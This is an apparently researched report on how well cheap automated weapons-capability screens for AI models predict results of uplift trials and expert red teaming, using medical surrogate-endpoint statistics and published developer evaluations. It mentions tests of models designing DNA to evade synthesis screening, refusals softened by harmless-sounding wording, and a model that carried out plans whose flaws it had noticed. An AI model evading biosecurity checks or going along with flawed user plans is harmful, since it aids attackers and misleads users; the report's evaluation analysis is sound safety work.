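Here *s* is the residual standard deviation, which measures how far the results scatter around the line. The mean score is *x̄*, and *S* is the sum of squared distances of the scores from that mean. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. It is large in small samples because the scatter is hard to estimate from few results.

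| Pairs | Half-width at the mean score | Half-width two standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.7 *s* | 23.2 *s* |
| 5 | 3.5 *s* | 4.7 *s* |
| 10 | 2.4 *s* | 2.9 *s* |
| 20 | 2.2 *s* | 2.4 *s* |

Suppose experts rate models from 0 to 4, a rating of 3 counts as capable, and the ratings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.4. For a model with an average score, the line predicts a rating of 2. With five pairs, the prediction interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4, so the model could be nearly useless to an attacker or well above the threshold. With twenty pairs, the interval runs from 1.1 to 2.9. The extra pairs lower the probability that the model is capable from about 5% to about 1%, even though the line and the scatter are the same.

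The fitted line has another advantage when developers verify mainly high-scoring models. Choosing models only by their scores distorts the correlation but doesn't bias the line. With a true correlation of 0.8, verifying only the top-scoring half of models would lower the expected correlation to about 0.63. An analyst can avoid this distortion by combining the fitted line with the scores of all screened models, verified or not. But the line then has to extend to low scores, where the developer has no deep evaluations and where any misses would be.

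### How medicine validates cheap measures

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A *surrogate endpoint* is a cheap or early measure, such as blood pressure or tumour growth, used in place of an outcome patients care about, such as a stroke or death. Relying on a bad surrogate can be deadly. *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes two heart drugs that reduced irregular heartbeats, as intended, but more than tripled deaths.

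Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard under which a measure is a surrogate only if a test for a treatment's effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice, the surrogate must capture the treatment's entire effect, so that among patients with the same surrogate history, the outcome does not depend on which treatment they received. The equivalent standard for an AI screen would require two models with the same score to give people the same amount of dangerous help.

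Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing drugs that lower it, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a written biology test might be adequate for comparing models that give only written advice, but it could miss the help another model gives by looking at photographs of an experiment. Prentice's standard helps find such gaps but is hard to meet. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, call it conceptually important but of limited practical use.

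Later methods compare many trials. Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the Evaluation of Potential Surrogate Markers*, proposed a model that needs only summary results. For each trial, the analyst needs the estimated effects on the surrogate and the true outcome, their standard errors, and the correlation between their errors. If *γ* is a trial's true effect on the surrogate, the model assumes that the true effect on the outcome is

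*α* + *βγ*, plus scatter with standard deviation *τ*.

For a perfect surrogate, the intercept *α* is zero, so no effect on the surrogate means no effect on the outcome. The slope *β* is not zero and *τ* is zero, so the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly. For AI, an analyst could replace *γ*, the effect on the surrogate, with a model's gain over a baseline on the screen, and replace the effect on the outcome with the model's effect in an uplift trial.

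Including the standard errors matters because random error in an uplift trial makes a screen look worse than it is. If the true correlation is 0.95 but 30% of the variation in trial results is noise, the expected correlation is about 0.8. With both cutoffs set at the medians, the apparent false-negative rate is then 20% instead of 10%.

Shared errors, by contrast, can make the relationship between two measures look stronger than it is. In *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) simulated sets of ten trials in which screening had no effect on late-stage cancers or deaths. A simple regression still found a significant relationship between the estimated effects on the two outcomes in 94% of the sets. If the screened group happened to have fewer late-stage cancers, it usually had fewer deaths too, because both counts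 came from the same people. An AI screen and an uplift trial normally use separate data, but weak elicitation can cause errors in both.

Molenberghs and colleagues describe a more demanding method that Buyse and colleagues published in 2000. It uses data on individual patients from several trials to estimate how closely the surrogate tracks the outcome in individual patients, and how closely a treatment's effect on the surrogate tracks its effect on the outcome across trials. The strength of each relationship is an *R*², the share of variation in one quantity that the other explains. Only the relationship across trials carries over directly to AI, because the model takes the screen, so individual trial participants have no screen scores of their own.

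Since an *R*² is hard to translate into a decision, researchers also calculate the *surrogate threshold effect*. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) defines this as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true outcome. Calculating it requires a fitted line and a prediction interval. A developer that wants to rule out a capability instead needs the highest score at which the whole prediction interval is still below the capability threshold.

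In the example with expert ratings, suppose scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and the predicted rating rises by 0.3 for every ten points. The predicted rating reaches the threshold of 3 at a score of about 83. But the developer can rule out a rating of 3 only for scores up to about 34 with five pairs, or up to about 54 with twenty pairs. More deep evaluations would therefore let the developer clear more models with the same screen.

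### How many trials this takes

Validations of medical surrogates often use dozens of trials. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of blood pressure drugs with 123 trials and 613,815 participants. In *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer*, 63 trials were available for comparing overall survival with progression-free survival, the time patients live without their cancer getting worse.

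Smaller sets give much less certain answers. *A New Frequentist Implementation of the Daniels and Hughes Bivariate Meta‐Analysis Model* (Jackson, Sweeting and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to six colorectal cancer trials. A Bayesian analysis put the slope between −0.13 and 1.37, a range that includes zero, or no relationship. A non-Bayesian analysis estimated the scatter as zero and gave a narrower interval, 0.42 to 1.13. Jackson and colleagues consider the Bayesian analysis the better description of the uncertainty when there are so few studies. Their simulations used 20 studies so that the model could be estimated adequately.

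Molenberghs and colleagues had only five trials of a schizophrenia drug. They warned that a regression on five points could give an unreliable or overly optimistic *R*², and their full model did not converge. A developer with six paired evaluations has much the same problem.

Even with enough trials, many surrogates are mediocre. Manyara and colleagues report a review of cancer trials in which 52% of surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less with the effect on survival, and only 23% had one of at least 0.85. For an AI screen with both cutoffs at the median, correlations of 0.7 and 0.85 would give false-negative rates of 25% and 18%. Belin and colleagues accepted progression-free survival as valid if the *R*² across trials was at least 0.6, which would give a false-negative rate of 22%. Of the 47 studies in which researchers had declared progression-free survival a good surrogate, 24 met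 this standard and 15 reported no quantitative support. A correlation that is acceptable in medicine may therefore be too low for a test meant to catch nearly every dangerous model.

### When both measures simply rise over time

A further complication is that almost everything about AI models improves from one generation to the next. Any two measures that rise over time will be correlated, even if neither helps to predict how the other departs from its trend. The invented results below show how strong this correlation can be.

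| Model generation | Screen score | Change | Success rate in uplift trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | | 5% | |
| 2 | 42 | +12 | 13% | +8 |
| 3 | 49 | +7 | 19% | +6 |
| 4 | 61 | +12 | 22% | +3 |
| 5 | 68 | +7 | 26% | +4 |
| 6 | 80 | +12 | 30% | +4 |

The correlation between scores and success rates is 0.98, which implies a false-negative rate of about 6% when both cutoffs are set at the medians. But the correlation between changes in score and changes in success rate from one generation to the next is zero. Success rates rose by an average of five percentage points both in generations whose scores rose by 12 points and in those whose scores rose by seven. Release dates would have predicted the trial results as well as the screen did.

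Comparing changes in this way is called *differencing*. It removes a steady trend, because a constant rise adds the same amount to every change, which doesn't affect the correlation. If the screen tracks the dangerous ability, larger jumps in the score should go with larger jumps in uplift.

With so few models, differencing is a weak test. Six generations give only five changes, and each change contains the errors of two measurements. With five changes, the 95% interval for a correlation of zero runs from about −0.88 to 0.88, so the screen in the invented results could still work, but the 0.98 is not good evidence that it does. Comparing models of about the same age from different developers would also reduce the effect of the trend, if they all took the same screen and deep evaluation.

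A shared trend isn't always misleading, since general ability may raise both the score and the danger. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that scores on its biology benchmark correlated with general reasoning ability across 11 models. A screen that mostly measures general ability could work well for ordinary new models but fail for an unusual one, such as a small model with extra training in biology.

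### Many answers from one model

One way to get more data is to compare individual answers instead of whole models. Researchers did this in RAND's study by asking models for step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques and having an automated grader score the answers against rubrics. The grader matched human experts using the same rubrics in preliminary checks, but Persaud and colleagues wrote that only a more rigorous study could settle how accurate it was. In later work at RAND, graders using a single rubric had average errors 9 to 25 percentage points lower than those of baseline automated graders.

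This is useful evidence about whether a computer can replace an expert in marking an answer, but a screen's false-negative rate depends on whether models that score below the cutoff can still give people dangerous help. A grader could agree with experts on every answer even if good written instructions made no difference to novices in a laboratory. It could also correctly mark a model's answers as poor even though the same model, in a long conversation, would help someone fix a failed experiment.

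McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers say whether they checked an automated grader against human experts, against another automated grader, or not at all. If experts checked it, the report should give their number and qualifications. This information makes it easier to trust that the screen's score accurately measures the answers, but it doesn't provide any paired evaluations.

Expert ratings of many answers have the same limit. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 15 experts rated 942 answers on five scales, including accuracy, completeness and novelty. All the answers came from one model, so they would count as only one model generation in an estimate of the miss rate, even if every answer also had an automated score.

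Collecting more answers from the same model reduces only part of the uncertainty. Suppose an analyst wants to know the average gap between automated scores and expert ratings across models. The gap has a standard deviation of 10 points between models and 30 points between answers from the same model. With 942 answers from one model, the standard error is about 10 points, nearly all of it from the choice of model. With 94 answers from each of ten models, almost the same total, it is 3.3 points. An uplift trial that reports results for several tasks has the same limitation, because it still tests only one model or a few.

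The schizophrenia researchers dealt with their shortage of trials in a similar way, grouping the patients in the five trials by which of 176 investigators had treated them. This gave an *R*² for treatment effects of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, consistently lower than when they used the trials as units. Molenberghs and colleagues concluded from the investigator results that the surrogate was not promising, but cautioned that some investigators had treated as few as two patients, too few to measure the variation within each group reliably.

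## Developers' published comparisons in biology and other weapons domains

Published results for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons include only one case in which a model had both a screen result and a deep evaluation that clearly found it capable, and the screen flagged that model. There is no clear case of a deep evaluation on a model that a screen had left unflagged. With one capable case and no misses, the 95% upper bound on the false-negative rate is 95%, so these results barely narrow the possible range.

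Half of the published pairs come from Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested two OpenAI models before their release. Amazon's study by Gupta and colleagues covers one model in four weapons domains. The table also draws on that study's summaries of two older evaluations and on Anthropic's system card results for Mythos 5.2, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

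| Model and domain | Screen score (cutoff) | Deep evaluation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology | – | Uplift trial, 8 to 10 people per group | 2.53 times the comparison group's result | – |
| Nova Premier, biology | – | Three experts, 120 prompts | Emerging capability | Below threshold |
| Claude Mythos Preview, biology | Virology task 0.81 (0.80); VCT 0.57 (0.221) | More than a dozen experts | Median uplift rating 2 of 4 | Treated as capable |
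| Claude Mythos 5, biology | Virology tasks 0.77 and 0.91 (0.80); VCT 0.56 (0.221); DNA test 2 of 10 (10) | Expert red teaming; five teams of three | Two experts rated it at or above specialist level; every team's plan had critical gaps | Treated as capable |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, biology | Virology tasks 0.81 and 0.87 (0.80); VCT 0.58 (0.221); DNA test 1 of 10 (10) | Expert red teaming | Median uplift rating 2 of 4 | Treated as capable |
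| Claude Mythos 5.2, biology | – | Two exercises, 16 participants each | No plan above 3 of 10 for feasibility | Below threshold for novel weapons |
| GPT-5.5, biology | VCT 52% (none set) | Three experts, about 22 hours | Strong reasoning, frequent refusals | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, biology | VCT about 54% (none set) | Manual testing by experts | Meaningful help to experts | – |
| Amazon model, chemical | Keyword test 97.8% (70%) | Trial, 137 participants | No material uplift | Below threshold |
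| Amazon model, biological | Keyword test 96% (70%) | Trial, 139 participants | No material uplift | Below threshold |
| Amazon model, radiological | Keyword test 96% (70%) | Trial, 120 participants | Material uplift | Capable |
| Amazon model, nuclear | Keyword test 97% (70%) | Trial, 135 participants | No material uplift | Below threshold |

*VCT is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory work. Its cutoff is the average expert score. A dash means that the source named above gives no result. "Treated as capable" refers to known weapons and is a precaution.*

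### Early trials had no screen

The first controlled studies compared people with and without a model but did not compare the results with those of a cheap test. Gupta and colleagues summarise two from 2024. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, randomly assigning each to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.64). OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

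Both studies could have missed a sizeable effect. If RAND's teams were split seven and eight, the difference between groups would have had to be about 1.6 standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In OpenAI's study, with 25 experts in each group, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations would have been enough for the same chance.

Since neither study found its model capable, they could at most have added correct clearances, even if a screen had tested the same models.

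In Anthropic's trial, users of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, did 2.53 times as well as the comparison group, against 1.70 times for users of the smaller Sonnet 4. Gupta and colleagues list these results as descriptive because each group had only 8 to 10 people and there was no significance test.

A screen that counted refusals as wrong answers might have cleared Opus 4. SecureBio reports that Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions in its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Under that scoring, Opus 4 would have scored below 10%, while GPT-5.5 scored 65%. This is the closest case in these sources to an unflagged model with signs of dangerous capability, but it isn't a confirmed miss because the low score is hypothetical and the trial was too small to be conclusive.

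### Anthropic's tests for known weapons

Anthropic uses three kinds of automated test for known biological weapons. In two long virology tasks, a model plans a complete process for obtaining a pathogen, and a score above 0.80 is notable. On the VCT, a score of at least 0.221, the expert average, is notable. The third test asks the model to design DNA that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. To reach this test's lower level of concern, the model must succeed with all ten target pathogens.

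Anthropic doesn't combine these results into a single pass or fail, so readers have to choose their own rule for deciding whether the tests flagged a model. For Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the answer depends on which rule they choose.

Mythos 5.1 passed both virology tasks and the VCT but succeeded with only one pathogen in the DNA test. Mythos 5 succeeded with two pathogens, and it also fell short on one virology task, scoring 0.77. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained at the time, yet Mythos Preview had scored 0.81 on that task and the older Opus 4.7 0.82. Anthropic attributes the lower score to Mythos 5's shorter answers, which often left out small steps that the rubric rewards, and doesn't regard it as a real loss of ability.

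If Anthropic is right, a change in writing style was enough to push a stronger model slightly below the cutoff. These four models scored between 0.77 and 0.82 on the task, so a cutoff of 0.75 would have flagged all of them and one of 0.85 would have flagged none.

Anthropic warns that the DNA test's automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and accept designs that would not produce a working virus, and it plans to retire the test. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, and it would be hard to defend including the test in a rule that requires a pass on every test.

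The deep evaluations don't settle whether these models are capable. The biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift rating of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 as equal or worse.

Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. If the first two ratings were 3s, as seems likely from the rubric, the median is 3 and the mean is 2. These ratings have no screen result to compare with, because all of the automated tests for known weapons concern biology.

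The trials of Mythos 5 were also small. One compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet on designing novel chemical agents. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet group. If the trial had scored success as yes or no and nobody had succeeded without the model, at least six of the seven with it would have had to succeed for Fisher's exact test to show a significant difference. If the model raised the chance of success from zero to 60%, that would happen only 16% of the time.

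Anthropic treats all three Mythos models that have screen scores in the table as capable of helping with known weapons, but only as a precaution. For Mythos 5, it cites the automated scores as some support for this decision. Counting these models as correct flags would therefore be partly circular, because the screen contributed to the decision it would be checked against.

### Novel weapons: flags without a capable model

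Anthropic has a separate, higher threshold for novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need. The company uses two automated tests as early indicators and describes both as "necessary but insufficient".

In one test, the model analyses RNA sequences and designs new ones. The first benchmark is the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, and Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 both exceeded it. In the other test, the model predicts whether modified shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly, and it has to do better than a simple use of an existing protein model. Anthropic reports that all its tested models since Claude Sonnet 4.6 have done so.

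These tests therefore flagged Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic judged all three to be below the threshold. If Anthropic was right, the flags were false positives and don't affect the false-negative rate.

The verdict on Mythos 5 was close. The strongest evidence of capability came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, used Mythos 5 to develop ways to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggested that the model had made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge.

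With six pairs, this result could easily be luck. If all the pairs were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five pairs, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

Anthropic found two main weaknesses in Mythos 5. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to accept a user's framing, sometimes carrying out plans whose flaws it had already noticed. Mythos 5.1 did not improve much on either weakness. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, released later in September, differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of its weaknesses.

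Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two November releases as the same underlying model, so they count as one generation. In exercises with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, but no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the threshold for novel weapons, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have put it above the threshold. Without a cutoff set in advance, it is hard to know which deep evaluation results would count as positive, and therefore when a cheap test has missed something.

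### SecureBio's tests of two OpenAI models

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. It gave the newer version four sets of expert-level questions. The model outscored every human expert on all four, except for one person who had answered only two questions. Any cutoff based on expert performance would have flagged the model.

The deep evaluation was less conclusive than the screen. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions. The models' scientific reasoning impressed them, and a series of experiments that GPT-5.5 proposed largely matched those in an unpublished study. But GPT-5.5 often refused to answer questions in the fields that two of the experts knew best, so they couldn't establish the extent of its knowledge.

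OpenAI had switched off its external content filters for these tests, but the model could still refuse requests, as it had been trained to do. Refusals hardly affected the question sets, and there were none on the VCT. Refusals can therefore cause a costly conversation with experts to miss knowledge that a cheap test has already found, so when the two disagree, the cheap test isn't always wrong.

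GPT-5.5's refusals were also poor evidence of what help it would give. It sometimes said it couldn't assist and then gave part of the answer. It refused some requests less firmly when they were worded to sound harmless, but SecureBio did not systematically test how easily users could get around refusals. SecureBio concluded that the model's caution probably limits how much it helps novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from its advice on research direction.

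*GPT-5.6 Sol* was released to a limited group in June, and SecureBio also tested a version without trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test of evading DNA synthesis checks in which the version without refusals set a new record, although its method would be inconvenient in practice. The version intended for release refused the task outright. A screen that tested only the release version and counted refusals as failures would have missed this ability.

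The experts who tested the model by hand found that it meaningfully helped experts with tasks that have both peaceful and dangerous uses, but still needed human judgement. SecureBio did not say in its summary whether the model met OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns help to novices. The true status of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both flagged, therefore remains uncertain.

### Amazon's trial in four domains

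The study by Gupta and colleagues, published in July 2026, is much larger and used criteria set in advance. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered. After checking their education and experience, the researchers had 527 usable participants, although the group sizes in the paper add up to 531. In chemistry, biology and radiology, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field. The nuclear domain had no minimum coursework requirement.

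Participants in each domain played the same invented attacker, with the same target and budget. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- One group planned an attack for six hours using only the internet, then returned for four hours to revise the plan with the model.
- Another group planned with only the internet and did not return.
- The third group had the model from the start.

This design separates two effects. Comparing first-day plans shows whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch, and comparing the first group's two versions shows whether it helps people improve an existing plan. In at least one domain, the model significantly improved plans in one comparison and significantly worsened them in the other.

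At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan, after staff had removed remarks that would have shown whether the author had used the model. Uplift counted as material only if both comparisons showed a significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale, and only the radiological domain met this standard. The gain there was clearest in the technical quality of plans written from scratch.

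The experts also estimated how likely each plan was to deliver the weapon or, in the nuclear domain, the nuclear material. Amazon compared the average estimates with the success rates of past plots.

| Domain | Estimated chance of delivery | Threshold from past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 17% |

The historical thresholds differ enough between domains to strongly affect the verdicts. An estimate of 11% fails in the chemical domain but would pass easily in the radiological one. The radiological threshold is uncertain because only 3 of 42 known plots led to the use of a weapon, a rate with a 95% interval of 1.5% to 19.5%. The radiological estimate of 23% is still above this range.

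The experts were judging plans that nobody carried out, so their estimates may be wrong. Amazon took the result seriously enough to change the model's training and content filters. In a retest, the altered model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The paper gives no scores for the retest, so the altered model can't be added as another pair.

### Why Amazon's keyword test is a weak screen

Amazon also used an automated test to judge whether the model had given technical instructions. The test used two lists of keywords, one typical of instructions and the other of scientific or technical writing. If one of the model's answers contained a word from each list, the whole conversation counted as instructional. The model met the criterion in a domain if more than 70% of the plans written with its help involved at least one such conversation.

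The test flagged the model in all four domains, with shares from 96% to 97.8%. This was almost certain to happen because there were 6,829 conversations for 353 plans, or about 19 per plan. Even if each conversation independently had only a 15% chance of qualifying, about 95% of plans would have at least one that did.

The scores also don't separate the radiological domain, the only one where the model gave material uplift, from the others. Biology had the same score, and the chemical and nuclear domains scored slightly higher. With a cutoff of 96.5% instead of 70%, the test would have flagged the chemical and nuclear domains and missed the radiological one. A difference of one or two plans would have changed the false-negative rate from 0/1 to 1/1.

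The test also isn't independent of the trial, because Amazon calculated the test score from participants' conversations with the model while they wrote their plans. If participants used the model badly, both the keyword count and the quality of the plans could have suffered. A developer also can't use this test to decide whether to run the trial, because it requires the trial's transcripts. A similar test using computer-generated prompts might produce different results.

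### Counting the four outcomes

The next table counts each combination of model, domain and capability threshold that has both results. It flags a model that passes any sub-test, and it flags the two OpenAI models because they outscored the experts.

| | Capable | Below threshold | No firm verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| **Not flagged** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The capable case is Amazon's model in the radiological domain. The six cases below the threshold are Amazon's model in the other three domains and three Claude models, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, for novel weapons. The five cases with no firm verdict are the same three Claude models for known weapons, plus GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4, Nova Premier and Mythos 5.2 are not counted because their rows have no screen result.

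The screens flagged the only case that reached the threshold, so the observed false-negative rate is 0/1, but they also flagged all six cases below it. A rule that flagged every model without testing it would have produced the same table. With a uniform prior, the single correct flag lowers the expected false-negative rate from 50% to 33%, and the 95th percentile is still 78%.

The bottom row, for unflagged models, is empty, so correcting a mistaken verdict couldn't reveal a miss. If Mythos 5 can help create novel weapons, it moves from a false alarm to a correct flag. The same would happen if the verdict on Amazon's model in the chemical domain were wrong. That model improved some operational aspects of existing plans, but not enough to meet the criterion. The false omission rate is 0/0, so the published pairs can't be used to estimate how often an unflagged model is capable.

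A different rule for combining sub-tests could put models in the bottom row. If Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 really can help with known weapons, despite the doubts about the precautionary verdicts on them, there are three capable cases, counting Amazon's radiological one.

| Rule for flagging a Claude model | Misses | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Passes any test | 0 of 3 | 63% |
| Passes both virology tasks and the VCT | 1 of 3 | 86% |
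| Passes all of these and the DNA test | 2 of 3 | 98% |

The most favourable count uses the "any" rule and adds Mythos Preview and both OpenAI models, which gives no misses in six cases and an upper bound of 39% on the miss rate. But this count treats five uncertain verdicts as positive and combines screens that have little in common. It also treats the three Mythos models as independent, although Anthropic released them within five months of each other.

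Changing the standard for Amazon's model doesn't help much either. If expert-level instruction is enough to count a model as capable, the keyword test caught all four capable cases, and the formula for independent cases gives an upper bound of 53% on the miss rate. But all four cases come from the same model and the same easily passed test. If together they are only as informative as one independent case, the bound is still 95%.

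### Why the results can't simply be pooled

More releases would help if developers kept their screens and thresholds the same, but both have changed within months. In September, Anthropic reported VCT scores from both an updated version of the test and the older one.

| Model | Older version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, and every score is far above 0.221. But the update reversed the ranking of the two models. If the cutoff had been 0.57, the older version would have flagged only Opus 5, and the updated version would have flagged only Mythos 5.

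The definition of success in the DNA test also became stricter between the two system cards. In June, "high concern" meant that the model could evade every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, it meant that the model met all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method.

Capability thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A verdict on a model under the old threshold may not apply under the new one, even if the test results stay the same.

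GPT-5.5's scores on SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge also differ between reports. In April, the pre-release version scored 53%. The later report gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. A different model version or different settings could explain the change, but an analyst combining the two reports would have to choose between the two GPT-5.5 scores.

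Deep evaluations are also hard to compare. Graders estimated that the work in the crop disease exercise with Mythos 5 would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The estimate was 15 days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The tasks were different, so the drop from 72.5 to 15 days doesn't show that Anthropic's models became less useful.

Saturation makes the older cutoffs even less informative. The lowest recent VCT score that Anthropic reports is 0.47, for Opus 4.8. This is more than twice the expert average, so that cutoff no longer distinguishes between recent Claude models.

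The 95% bound therefore applies only to Amazon's keyword test, with its 70% cutoff and standard for material uplift. There is no confirmed capable case for Anthropic's virology tests or SecureBio's question sets, so the upper bound on their false-negative rates is 100%.

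## Randomised trials with human participants

Outside researchers have run larger uplift trials than most of the developers' own. In two of these trials, researchers tested much the same AI models in 2025 but reached different conclusions about how much the models help novices in biology. The models had already done very well on automated tests, so neither trial could reveal a capability that those tests had missed.

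### The laboratory trial of 2025

The 153 novices in the trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that used low-risk materials to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and the inventory they ordered from included irrelevant materials. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

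People in the AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the usual safety classifiers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the team chose these companies' models for their performance on three biology benchmarks, including the VCT. METR notes that one of these models, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A VCT cutoff set at the average expert score would therefore have flagged o3.

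The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, joining pieces of DNA, and producing harmless virus particles. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
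|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences after the warm-up was statistically significant. Because so few people completed the core tasks, the trial had little power to detect even a doubling.

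The team also combined the five tasks in a partially pooled model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

The pooled estimate also covers a single task rather than a whole workflow. Gains on separate tasks can multiply, so if AI raised success 1.42-fold at each of three independent tasks, the share of people who completed all three would nearly triple (1.42³ is 2.9). But for the three core tasks in this trial, the same model estimated a gain of only 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that the AI group did no better at cloning.

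Some of the other results favour AI more clearly. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, a significantly larger share succeeded at cell culture with AI (80%) than without it (62.5%). Leaving out people who dropped out can bias a comparison, although here 64 people remained in each group. The team also did not correct for testing several tasks. A developer could still reach opposite conclusions from this trial, depending on whether its threshold required help with cell culture or with the whole workflow.

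### Bad advice or inexperienced hands?

Some people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Others thought that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. If later models give better written advice, it might do little for someone who lacks practical skill, but it should help someone who failed because the advice was wrong.

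*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND using the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The reanalysis examined the cloning task closely. Before starting the laboratory work for this task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. This is a purely computational problem, so a good model should be able to solve it if the user provides enough context.

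The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed which fragments they used in their last attempt.

| Participants with AI | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right fragments | 56 | 33 |
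| Also used a suitable method | not counted | 29 |
| Completed the cloning task | 12 | 12 |

In the original count, only 12 of 56 people with the right materials (21%) succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. The new count covers the 29 people who used a workable combination and method, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with good advice. People who picked the right fragments may also have been more careful or more skilled in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway. These counts cover only the AI group, and the internet group did about as well at cloning. The counts therefore help to explain why AI didn't give people an advantage, but they don't measure how large the advantage could have been.

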